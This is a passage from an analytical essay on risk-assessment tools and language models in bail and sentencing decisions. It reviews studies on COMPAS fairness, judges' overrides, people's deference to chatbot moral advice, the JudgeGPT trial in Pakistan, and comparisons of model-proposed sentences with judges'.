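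The full policy would also release people whom judges had jailed. To test it, the researchers assumed a worst case in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Even then, 58% of the simulated reduction in missed court dates remained, as did 44% of the reduction in jailing, so hidden information is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The simulations assume that judges would follow the program every time, and the results may not apply to other tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment, a simpler tool already in use, wrongly predicted reoffending more often than the judges did.

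Sentencing is a harder test than bail, where the legal question is much narrower. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail for that reason, and warn that it would be foolish to conclude that an algorithm could improve sentencing just because it predicts recidivism. At sentencing, judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a judge who imprisons a low-risk offender for a grave assault may have predicted the risk correctly and chosen prison for other reasons.

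Keeping a defendant in jail before trial prevents them from skipping court, so the only uncertainty is whether they would skip it if released. In the burglary case, the judge needs to know how each sentence would change the risk of a later offence. The 35% estimate doesn't show whether 12 months in prison would raise or lower that risk.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) simulated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed a sentencing tool that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much extra crime is acceptable in return for less imprisonment.

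### How much risk is too much?

A simple formula shows how the answer depends on values. Suppose the judge in the burglary case cares about only two mistakes: imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended, and releasing someone who then commits an offence. Suppose also that prison would certainly prevent the offence. Let p be the chance of an offence after release, c1 how bad the first mistake is, and c2 how bad the second is.

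The expected cost of probation is p × c2, because the judge makes a mistake only if the person offends. The expected cost of prison is (1 − p) × c1, because the judge makes a mistake only if the person would not have offended. Prison has the lower expected cost when p × c2 is greater than (1 − p) × c1, which is the same as saying that:

p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

The table applies this to the burglar's 35%, with the cost of needless prison set at 1.

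| How bad is an offence after release? | Threshold for prison | Expected cost of probation | Expected cost of prison | Advice at p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as needless prison (c2 = c1) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Probation |
| Three times as bad (c2 = 3c1) | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.65 | Prison |

Two judges who accept the same risk estimate can reach opposite decisions without either making a factual error, because they may disagree about how bad a new offence is compared with needless prison. The advice changes when the offence is judged to be about 1.86 times as bad. Better data on reoffending would not show whether the right ratio is above or below that.

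Any fixed risk threshold for imprisonment implies a judgment about how much worse a violent offence is than a needless prison term, even if nobody states it. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a tool called OxRec predicted violent reoffending over two years in 1,770 people. It reported an AUC of 0.71 and used a preset threshold of 40% to check the predictions. A court that imprisoned everyone above that threshold would be treating a violent offence as only 1.5 times (60/40) as bad as a needless prison term. Many people would put the ratio much higher, and others would want to know how long the prison term was.

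The result still depends on facts. In the burglary case, the estimate covers two years but the prison term would last only one. If prison therefore prevented only half of the offences, then with c2 = 3c1 the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.40, and the advice would change back to probation. The same would happen if the tool had overestimated the risk and the true figure were 18%. A judge who relies on the formula needs to examine the estimate as carefully as the costs.

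The formula also leaves out much of what makes the case hard, including the child, the victim's fear and how much punishment the burglary deserves. It treats every new offence as equally bad, although a rearrest might be for shoplifting or for robbery. A judge could add terms for all of these, but choosing their weights would be another moral judgment.

### Why one tool can't satisfy every standard of fairness

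The argument about whether COMPAS is racially biased depended on a similar choice. Larson and colleagues at ProPublica found that, among defendants who had not reoffended within two years, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were about equally accurate for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended.

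ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers. ProPublica compared false positive rates, meaning the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend. Northpointe, in its defence, compared how often a flag was correct. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can treat them equally on one measure and very unequally on the other.

An invented example shows why. Two groups each contain 1,000 people. In both, 60% of the people the tool flags as likely to reoffend do so, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

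| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged by the tool | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged by the tool | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (about 17%) |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely as a similar person in group B to be flagged. If the tool still caught 60% of reoffenders in both groups, but its false positive rate in group B rose to match group A's 40%, it would wrongly flag 280 people in group B. Only 180 of its 460 flags there, or about 39%, would be correct. Flagged people would then have a 60% chance of reoffending in group A but a 39% chance in group B, so a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on group B.

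Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, except in highly unusual circumstances such as equal reoffending rates, no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Someone has to decide which measures matter more. An offender who would not have reoffended will naturally care about the false positive rate, which measures the chance of being wrongly flagged. A judge who wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone will care more about how often flags are correct. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, a 2025 study of British machine-learning models, describes adjusting them to meet "at least one definition of fairness", which leaves open whether that definition is the right one.

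The reoffending rates may also be misleading. If the police watch group A more closely, some of the gap between 50% and 30% reflects policing, and a tool that looks equally accurate for both groups may reproduce that difference. Leaving race out of the tool doesn't solve this, because other facts, such as age, can correlate with race. Because nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) had to develop new methods to estimate discrimination in bail predictions.

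### Should predicted risk increase punishment?

Even a perfectly calibrated tool would not settle whether a court should punish someone more because of offences they might commit. On a retributive view, the court should not, because those offences have not happened. If a court imprisons 100 burglars because each has a 35% risk of rearrest, it imprisons about 65 people who would not have been arrested again.

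One reply is that protecting the public is a recognised purpose of sentencing, and that states sometimes confine people who have done nothing wrong, such as those quarantined with a dangerous infection. But quarantine carries no blame, and the state has reason to make it as comfortable as possible. A prison sentence condemns people as well as confining them, so it needs further justification.

The strength of the objection depends on what sentence the burglary deserves. If it deserves 12 months in prison, the 65 get no more than they deserve, and a low score is a reason to be lenient with others. If it deserves probation at most, a prison sentence punishes them more than they deserve, for crimes they were never going to commit. Under a compromise called limiting retributivism, a court chooses a sentence within the range the crime deserves, based on other aims, including public protection.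 This prevents the worst injustices, but two people who committed identical burglaries could still receive different sentences because of their scores, and someone would still have to decide how wide the range should be.

Some facts that raise a risk score are also reasons to punish less. Morgan's judge shortened his sentence for dangerous driving partly because he was young, but youth raises the COMPAS score for violence. Problems with work or education also raise that score, though a judge might see them as hardships that make an offender less blameworthy. A judge who cuts the burglar's sentence because of youth and then increases it because of a high score may undo the first decision without realising it. To avoid this, the judge would need to know how much of the score comes from age.

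Courts could use risk scores only to reduce punishment, as Virginia's legislature mainly intended when it introduced its tool. This is easier to defend, because no one gets a harsher sentence than they would have without the score. But it doesn't remove the problem entirely. If two burglars would both have served 12 months in prison, and only the one with the lower score gets probation instead, the other still goes to prison when a lower score would have prevented it.

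Refusing to look at scores also has a drawback, because judges who care about public safety will still form their own impressions of who is dangerous. Those impressions are usually less accurate than a tool's estimates, and an offender can't easily challenge them. A judge could also use the estimate in ways that restrict liberty less, such as deciding how closely to supervise the burglar on probation or whether to offer help with drugs or work. The Wisconsin court in Loomis's case similarly allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to decide how severe a sentence should be.

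## Do people and judges respond differently to AI advice when the question is moral?

Wisconsin bars judges from using COMPAS scores to decide how severe a sentence should be, but the rule works only if judges who have seen a score can keep it from influencing that decision. It also matters whether judges would find advice about what is right easier or harder to set aside than a risk score.

People tend to say they don't want machines making moral decisions, yet in experiments they often adopt a chatbot's moral advice. Judges, by contrast, often depart from the risk scores they receive. These studies can't show whether AI advice is more influential when the question is moral, because the moral experiments tested members of the public on imaginary dilemmas, while most of the evidence on judges comes from statistical tools in real cases. None of the studies gave the same people both moral and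 non-moral questions and compared the answers.

### What people say about machines and morality

Later researchers often start from the aversion described in the title of Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, trace it to the belief that morality requires a human mind, capable of compassion and ethical awareness. People also want someone to answer for a bad decision, and decisions made by a system whose workings are hidden are hard to explain.

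The aversion seems to depend on the AI's role. Across five studies, Nyilasy and colleagues found that consumers rated AI more positively than humans when its role was to uphold a rule that people had already settled. One of their examples is a clothing company that has committed to avoiding forced labour. An AI that checks suppliers against this commitment doesn't decide whether forced labour is wrong. The researchers attribute the preference to a belief that AI has no ulterior motives, such as a wish for money or status.

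Sentencing includes both kinds of work. Judges apply a settled rule when they check whether a proposed sentence falls within the guideline range, but they have no such rule for deciding how much the victim's fear should add to it. People might welcome AI for the first task and reject it for the second. But these participants were consumers, and they may think differently about courts.

These attitudes about what role a machine should have don't show how its advice affects people's own judgment.

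### Advice on the bridge dilemma

In the bridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Most people think pushing the stranger would be wrong. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested how far advice could change that judgment.

Their online experiment in May 2023 had 1,269 participants after exclusions. Before answering, each person read a short exchange in which an adviser recommended either sacrificing one life to save five or not doing so. ChatGPT had written the advice in December 2022, but the researchers told some participants it came from a moral adviser. They also showed some participants only the recommendation, without the supporting argument. The table gives the share of people who then said pushing the stranger was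 right.

| Named adviser | Argument included? | After advice in favour | After advice against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice had a very large effect, but neither the argument nor the name of the adviser had a statistically significant one. The figures for ChatGPT with an argument are close to those in the researchers' 2023 study, where 63% approved of pushing after advice in favour and 25% after advice against.

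People who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority at only 2.79 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it offered an argument, compared with 3.19 for the moral adviser. Yet they found the same words more plausible when they believed ChatGPT had written them. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma distressing, accept any advice as a way out, and justify their answer to themselves afterwards. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it.

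The gap of 43 percentage points between 70% and 27% compares people who were given opposite advice. It doesn't show how many changed their minds, because everyone received advice and nobody answered before reading it. The analysis also left out participants who could not say afterwards who had advised them or what the advice was. They had probably paid less attention to it, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller.

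### Do people weigh the reasons?

Most objections to relying on moral advice apply to people who defer to it, not to those who find its reasons convincing. Landes, Francis and Everett (*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, 2026) tried to separate deferring from being convinced in three experiments with British participants, using dilemmas closer to ordinary life. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell their uncle a laptop for $200, then discovers they could get $300 for it online.

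In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six such dilemmas. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, the average answer was about 13 points closer to the selfish option after selfish advice than after advice to put the other person first. People rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but they followed both about equally.

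The second experiment tested whether people would be more careful with a chatbot's advice after seeing it perform badly. The 490 participants answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered the dilemma again after reading its advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be useless for some participants. When one of them asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

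People noticed the difference in quality, rating the useless version −33 on average and the good version 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. But when the chatbot later gave sensible-sounding advice on the dilemma, its earlier performance made no detectable difference to how far people followed that advice. Answers moved by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. This gives some reason to doubt that users will learn from a system's mistakes.

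The third experiment gave all 663 participants a selfish recommendation but varied the reasons for it. Some saw sensible reasons, some saw only a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons had no detectable further effect. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way, which the researchers had not predicted. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, go along with it.

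That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. The restatement of the laptop dilemma mentioned that the online price was $300, so participants could have worked out for themselves the main reason to sell online. A harder test would use good reasons that people are unlikely to come up with on their own. If those made no difference either, the case for deference would be much stronger.

Reasons did matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study from a neuroscience laboratory at the Russian bank Sberbank. The study adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors posing as participants all gave the same answer before the real participant spoke. The 165 participants answered 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answers they heard first went against accepted moral norms.

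One group heard those answers from six actors on a video call. Another heard them from what seemed to be an AI system, and a third heard them from the same system with a sentence or two of ethical reasoning added. A control group answered alone. The supposed AI was a member of the research team playing recordings in a robotic voice.

On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the group that heard the actors scored 1.12, compared with 1.23 for AI with reasons and 1.56 for AI without them. AI without reasons had significantly less influence than either of the others. The difference between the actors and the AI with reasons was not significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, this doesn't show that their influence was equal. The paper's definition of the index is also confusing, because it counts agreement with the control group as conformity, although agreement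 with people who heard no advice would normally suggest independence.

Participants answered each question both aloud and privately in writing. In the group with the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's advice with reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that people pretended to agree with the crowd but really accepted the AI's reasoning. The figures suggest that hardly anyone pretended to agree with the AI, but they don't show that the new opinions would last, because participants wrote their answers during the same session.

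Reasons may have mattered here but not in the other two studies because this advice kept going against what participants thought was right. Some participants who heard no reasons told interviewers that the system must be undertrained. People may reject a recommendation that looks wrong when it comes without a reason, but accept it when it comes with a principle. If so, language models' ability to argue for almost anything matters most when their advice is doubtful.

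### Choosing an adviser, and refusing one

Outside a laboratory, people can choose whom to ask for advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied how 121 people in the United States and Britain chose among three chatbots. The researchers used a questionnaire about each person's values to work out which option those values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas.

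Suppose someone who values family above career has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. One chatbot recommends the family time because being present is how they care for their children. A second gives the same advice for a reason the person cares less about, such as staying free for a bigger job later. A third recommends the promotion because the money would help them look after the family.

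When participants chose which chatbot they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that shared their values but challenged their decision 40% of the time. They picked the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Many people apparently wanted their conclusion challenged, which fits the idea that moral advice is most useful when it prompts people to reconsider.

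However, the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and didn't ask people what they would have done, so the advice meant to challenge them may sometimes have matched what they already wanted to do.

When participants considered giving the chatbots new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, they no longer reliably preferred one chatbot over the others, and more people refused to use any of them. They refused in 12% of choices when they would only consult the chatbot, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

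The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because it used the same six tasks. The drafting questions involved different situations, which may partly explain the 27%. The third of people with the most pronounced values refused drafts 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the least pronounced values. All the choices were hypothetical.

The rising refusals help explain how people can dislike machines making moral decisions and still follow their advice. People object more as the machine gains control, but it can change a decision through advice alone. A judge could sincerely refuse to let an AI system sentence the burglar, ask it for a second opinion, and end up imposing the 12 months it suggested.

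### A bail trial in Wisconsin

Unlike online volunteers, judges have legal training and experience of similar cases, and their decisions have consequences for real people. Judges are also harder to study because, as in New York, nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial concerned bail, so its question was largely technical. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge could require a cash deposit or release the person on a signed promise. The Public Safety Assessment, a statistical tool, used the defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new offence and a new violent offence. A formula then turned these ratings into a recommendation for or against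 cash bail.

The analysis covered 1,891 cases. Chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case, and the same judge decided cases with and without it. The decision went against the recommendation in just over 30% of cases.

In the other 70%, the judge agreed with the tool but was not necessarily following its advice. The two often agreed even when the judge had not seen the recommendation, and seeing it raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points. The rate at which judges agree with a tool therefore greatly overstates its influence.

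For the main results, the researchers defined two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new offence if released without it, and releasing someone without cash bail who then committed one. Only the second can be observed directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare how often the first occurred in each group.

Suppose, for example, that in each group, 75 of every 100 defendants would commit no offence if released without cash bail. If the judge releases 55 of those 75 without the tool's help and 60 with it, unnecessary bail falls from 20 cases to 15. Researchers can't observe that total of 75, but random assignment makes it roughly the same in both groups, so they can tell that five more correct releases mean five fewer cases of unnecessary bail.

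In the real trial, the recommendations produced no significant change in either kind of error or in the total. The same was true when the researchers looked separately at men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

The tool would not have done better alone. If it had decided every case, substantially more people would have faced unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in releases followed by a new offence. As with the burglar's risk score, the comparison depends partly on how bad each error is. The judge was clearly better than the tool if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Someone who thinks the new offence is worse can't conclude this, but the researchers found no support for the tool at any ratio they tested.

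These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate their method. The trial also tested only one fairly simple tool in one county. The New York simulation found large possible gains from a more sophisticated program, but assumed that judges would obey it. The Dane County trial is still a useful check on that assumption, because the judge there mostly decided cases as before.

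### Low-risk offenders in Virginia

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Software scored each offender's risk and recommended an alternative to jail, such as probation, for those at low risk. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, found that these recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Offenders with a recommendation had jail terms nearly a month shorter on average.

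When the tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.71% if the judge jailed them instead. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both imprisonment and reoffending.

The comparison can't establish that, because judges did not choose at random whom to jail. They may have noticed signs of risk that the score left out. If they tended to jail people who had just lost their homes, for example, that group might have reoffended more often even if jail made no difference. Jail could also have made people more likely to reoffend by causing them to lose their jobs. Both explanations fit the figures, and they have opposite implications for whether judges should override the tool.

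Stevenson and Doleac's simulation of Virginia sentencing was less encouraging, because following the tool every time slightly increased reoffending. Both studies suggest that following such a tool reduces imprisonment, but their results differ on whether it also increases crime.

The Tulane study also found a racial gap in how judges used the advice. Judges generally treated Black and white defendants equally harshly on the basis of their risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, they were more likely to reject the recommendation if the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their average jail term was a month longer. Judges have long treated women more leniently than men, but this gap became smaller.

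This shows a practical weakness in using risk scores only to reduce punishment. The racial gap can widen even if the tool makes no one's sentence harsher, because judges may follow its lenient recommendations more often for white offenders. Checking the software for bias would not reveal this problem, since it arises after the software makes its recommendation. A court would have to compare how judges respond to the same recommendation for different groups.

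### When does an override help?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the tools, and there is little evidence on when doing so improves the decision.

Good and bad overrides can look the same. A judge sees facts that the score leaves out, such as signs of remorse, and some of these may predict what the defendant will do. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may also react to things that predict very little, such as the defendant's manner, or may be tired. An override improves the prediction when the extra information is good enough to outweigh this noise.

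In Dane County, when the tool and the judge disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. The judge's leniency seems to have been sound overall, since following the tool's recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail. But seeing the recommendations did not make the judge noticeably better at telling which ones to reject.

The researchers also found that the tool would help most if the judge saw its recommendation only when the defendant had fairly high scores for missing court and for new offences, together with a warning flag for violence. Compared with never showing the recommendation, showing it in just those cases would have prevented only about one error in every 100 cases.

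In Virginia, by contrast, the overrides that attracted attention were those in which judges jailed people the tool had rated as low risk. About three-quarters of these people did not reoffend. Many of the jail terms may therefore have done little for public safety, although nobody knows how many of them would have reoffended on probation.

In other overrides, the judge accepts the tool's estimate but thinks the offence deserves a different sentence. A researcher who counted it as an error to jail a low-risk offender who did not reoffend would be treating public protection as the only purpose of the sentence.

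Courts could make overrides easier to assess by asking judges to record why they departed from the advice. Researchers could then separate cases in which the judge had information the tool lacked from cases in which the judge gave priority to an aim other than preventing reoffending. They could use reoffending records to check whether the first group of overrides improved the predictions, but not whether the second group was right, because those overrides depended on what the judge thought the sentence was for.

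### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to develop JudgeGPT, a language-model chatbot that draws on the country's laws and past rulings. *Courts of Tomorrow* reports a trial of the chatbot with 1,559 judges, roughly half of the country's trial judges, in 118 courts. Before the trial began, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with tools such as ChatGPT.

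The researchers randomly divided the judges into three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course but had no access to the chatbot. Among judges with access, the JudgeGPT training increased use of the chatbot fourfold compared with the general course.

Courts with more judges in the first group also resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with a median level of exposure resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, which is 6.3% of the average district's total. The judges did not report heavier workloads. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments rose slightly on an expert-validated measure that used a language model. The researchers found little evidence that gender or religious bias in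 the judges' writing changed.

The evidence on resolved cases is less direct. Judges were randomly chosen to receive the chatbot, but Pakistan's records count resolved cases by district, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer judges who received it. The results held up in several checks of this comparison.

Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting. The targeted training led them to use it more for improving and summarising text, and less for writing whole passages or answering open-ended legal questions, where invented answers are more likely and take longer to check. This matters for moral judgment as well as accuracy, because a judge who asks a chatbot to draft the reasons for a sentencing decision may also accept the priorities in its draft, whereas one who asks it to tidy a paragraph has already decided what the paragraph should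 say.

The trial did not measure whether sentences were just. Its figures cover civil disputes about land, contracts and families as well as criminal cases. A court can also resolve cases faster without deciding them better. The fall in appeals is mildly reassuring, but people may also appeal less because a clearer judgment persuades them to accept the same outcome, or because they can't afford to go on. If JudgeGPT had made every prison term slightly too long, the number of resolved cases and the quality of the writing might not have shown it.

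### What is known about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The studies of risk tools give little evidence that judges generally have this bias. In Dane County, seeing a recommendation changed few decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges elsewhere often overrode recommendations.

But frequent overrides don't prove that judges scrutinise the advice carefully. Judges can ignore a tool without thinking, and the racial gap in Virginia suggests that they considered some recommendations less fairly than others. Ho proposes that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from AI advice. That could help with biased overrides, but it would make agreeing with the tool the easier option, and judges also need to pause when they are about to follow a bad recommendation.

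The experiments on moral advice are more concerning. People followed recommendations that came without reasons, and they followed a chatbot that had just given them ridiculous advice, although obvious nonsense did put them off. In court, the more likely danger is a well-written AI draft that gives some consideration too much weight. Judges may be better than the public at spotting this because they have to hear both sides and explain their decisions, but none of the studies above tested whether they are.

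Researchers could test this directly by giving judges the same burglary file and randomly varying the advice. Some judges would see only the 35% estimate, and others would see a draft proposing probation or 12 months in prison. Some drafts could contain a planted flaw, such as failing to mention the child. If judges who saw a flawed draft imposed longer sentences than those who saw no draft, that would be evidence of automation bias on the moral question itself.

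Until someone runs such a trial, the findings on risk tools are a poor guide to language models. A judge who reads a risk estimate of 35% still has to work out the sentence and the reasons for it, while a judge who reads a complete draft can sign it and has to write something else only to disagree. Researchers can easily see when a judge has rejected a recommendation of probation, but it is much harder to tell which parts of an edited draft the judge would have written anyway. They can also eventually use records to check whether a group of risk estimates was accurate, but not whether 12 months was too long for what the burglar did.

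Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, but the result doesn't fill this gap. They gave Llama 3, an open-source model that newer systems have long surpassed, only the few facts that the risk tool used, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the tool, it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, but no judge saw its advice.

A chatbot's answer can depend on how a judge phrases the question, a problem that a fixed risk score largely avoids. When Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT for advice on sacrificing one life to save five, it sometimes argued for and sometimes against, although the questions differed only in wording. A judge who already leans towards prison could rephrase a question until the answer supports prison. The judge would be seeking support for that leaning rather than deferring to the chatbot, but the support could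 make a doubtful sentence look as though someone else had checked it.

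## Can a language model propose a just sentence?

A judge in the burglary case could ask a language model what sentence courts usually give for such an offence, or what sentence this offender deserves. The model might answer "12 months" to both questions. The first answer is a prediction that anyone with access to court records can check, while the second is a moral judgment. If courts had punished burglars too harshly for twenty years, 12 months could be an accurate prediction and still be an unjust sentence.

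Most researchers test how closely a model's sentences match those of judges, because those are the only sentences available for comparison. Some of them conclude that models could sentence better than judges, but a close match doesn't show this without further argument.

### How well do models predict sentences?

Software can often predict from the facts which offence a court will name and which law it will apply, but the length of the sentence is harder to predict. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted Chinese prison terms into ten ranges, such as six to nine months, and tested how often a model picked the same range as the court. Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose model, did so in 37% of cases in one collection and 38% in another. A much simpler program, trained on past cases and looking only at which words appear,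 managed 33% and 42%.

Some of the wrong answers may have been close, since sentences of eight and ten months fall in different ranges. But one case shows how a model could go badly wrong. A man named Deng defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan in Hunan province, then confessed, repaid the money and won the victim's forgiveness. Chinese law allows up to three years in prison for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years if the amount is "huge". Under rules issued by Hunan's high court, 50,000 yuan counts as huge, and Deng got three years. A model that lacked this local rule could start from the wrong range.

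Chen and colleagues improved accuracy with a system that searches statutes, guidelines and past cases as it works. Such a system could find the Hunan threshold, but someone would still have to decide how much Deng's confession and the victim's forgiveness should count.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study at the University of Haifa, had more encouraging results. It reports a strong correlation between models' sentences and those that courts had passed, and similar overall severity. Different models also tended to agree. The models date from October 2024 or earlier, since Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the study's data that month in *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*. An earlier study, *AI in terrorism sentencing*, also found that AI predictions were close to the sentences Israeli courts had given for attempted murder, but that the AI had difficulty with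 the particular details of a case.

A strong correlation is easier to achieve than an accurate prediction. If courts gave three offenders 10, 20 and 30 months and a model proposed 14, 24 and 34, the correlation would be perfect even though every sentence was four months too long. The Haifa and Chinese results may therefore differ partly because the researchers used different measures.

### Models against 123 retired judges

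The second Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. The judges and the models proposed sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence.

The researchers tried three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt gives the model the task without examples, a few-shot prompt adds some examples, and a chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to work through the problem step by step before answering.

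The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Every model deviated less from the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence in either case. They treat the judges' average as a minimal standard and argue that a model that does better than judges by this standard is closer to any plausible correct answer. They conclude that, with proper prompts, models can sentence more accurately than judges.

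The finding about variation needs some care because repeated answers from one model are more like one judge deciding the same case many times than 123 judges each deciding it once. Less variation is also not always an improvement. If two identical offenders deserve 12 months, but one gets 12 and the other gets 24, giving both 24 months would remove the disparity but make the first sentence unjust too. *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that if the complaint about disparity rests on a retributive idea of proportion, more uniform sentences are not necessarily better.

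### Is the judges' average a good benchmark?

An invented example shows what the test can and can't detect. Five judges give the same offender 12, 18, 24, 30 and 36 months. The average is 24 months, and the judges' sentences differ from it by 12, 6, 0, 6 and 12 months, or 7.2 months on average. A model that proposes 22 months differs from it by only 2, so it does better on the test than the typical judge.

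Suppose the just sentence is 18 months. The judge who gave 18 months was right, but is 6 months from the average and so scores worse than the model, which was 4 months too harsh. The five judges' average sentence was 6 months too harsh, but the test can't show this because it uses that average as the standard.

The Haifa researchers could correctly reply that the model is still closer to 18 months than most of the judges are. When some judges are too harsh and others too lenient, their errors partly cancel out, so the average is never further from the right answer than the judges typically are. A model that stays near the average gets most of this benefit. The table shows the example's results for different views of the just sentence, counting probation as zero months in prison.

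| Just sentence | Judges' average error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 24 months | 22 months |
| 18 months | 8.4 months | 4 months |
| 24 months | 7.2 months | 2 months |
| 36 months | 12 months | 14 months |

The model does better than the typical judge in three of the four rows. It does worse in the last because it is slightly more lenient than the average, so the claim that it must be closer to any plausible answer is too strong. The first row is more worrying, because if the offender deserved probation, the model would propose 22 months of undeserved prison and still be closer to the just sentence than the typical judge.

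The benefit also comes from averaging, which doesn't require AI. A court that averaged five judges' proposed sentences would get 24 months in this example. This would take more of the judges' time, but comparing the model with their average is fairer than comparing it with a single judge.

A model can also do well on this test by giving the usual sentence and hardly adjusting it to the facts of each case. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard that courts often apply. The models' answers varied much less than people's, even on questions where a typical model answer was within the human range.

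In the burglary case, that could deprive the judge of useful information. If half of all judges would choose probation and half would choose prison, the judge should know that the case is close, but a model that recommends prison every time would make it look easy. The Haifa study also included only two cases, so it provides little evidence of how well the models adjust a sentence when the facts change. Researchers could, for example, give judges and models the burglary case with and without the child and compare how much each group's sentences change.

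### Following the law or doing justice

Models may also base their decisions on different reasons than judges do. In an early experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The model had to decide whether to uphold the lower court's decision. The four versions of the case paired a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that either followed precedent or departed from it.

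Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant didn't. Law students in the earlier research had responded in the same way. Lawyers call someone who sticks to the legal rules like this a formalist. The defendant's portrayal did influence the judges, and precedent mattered less to them.

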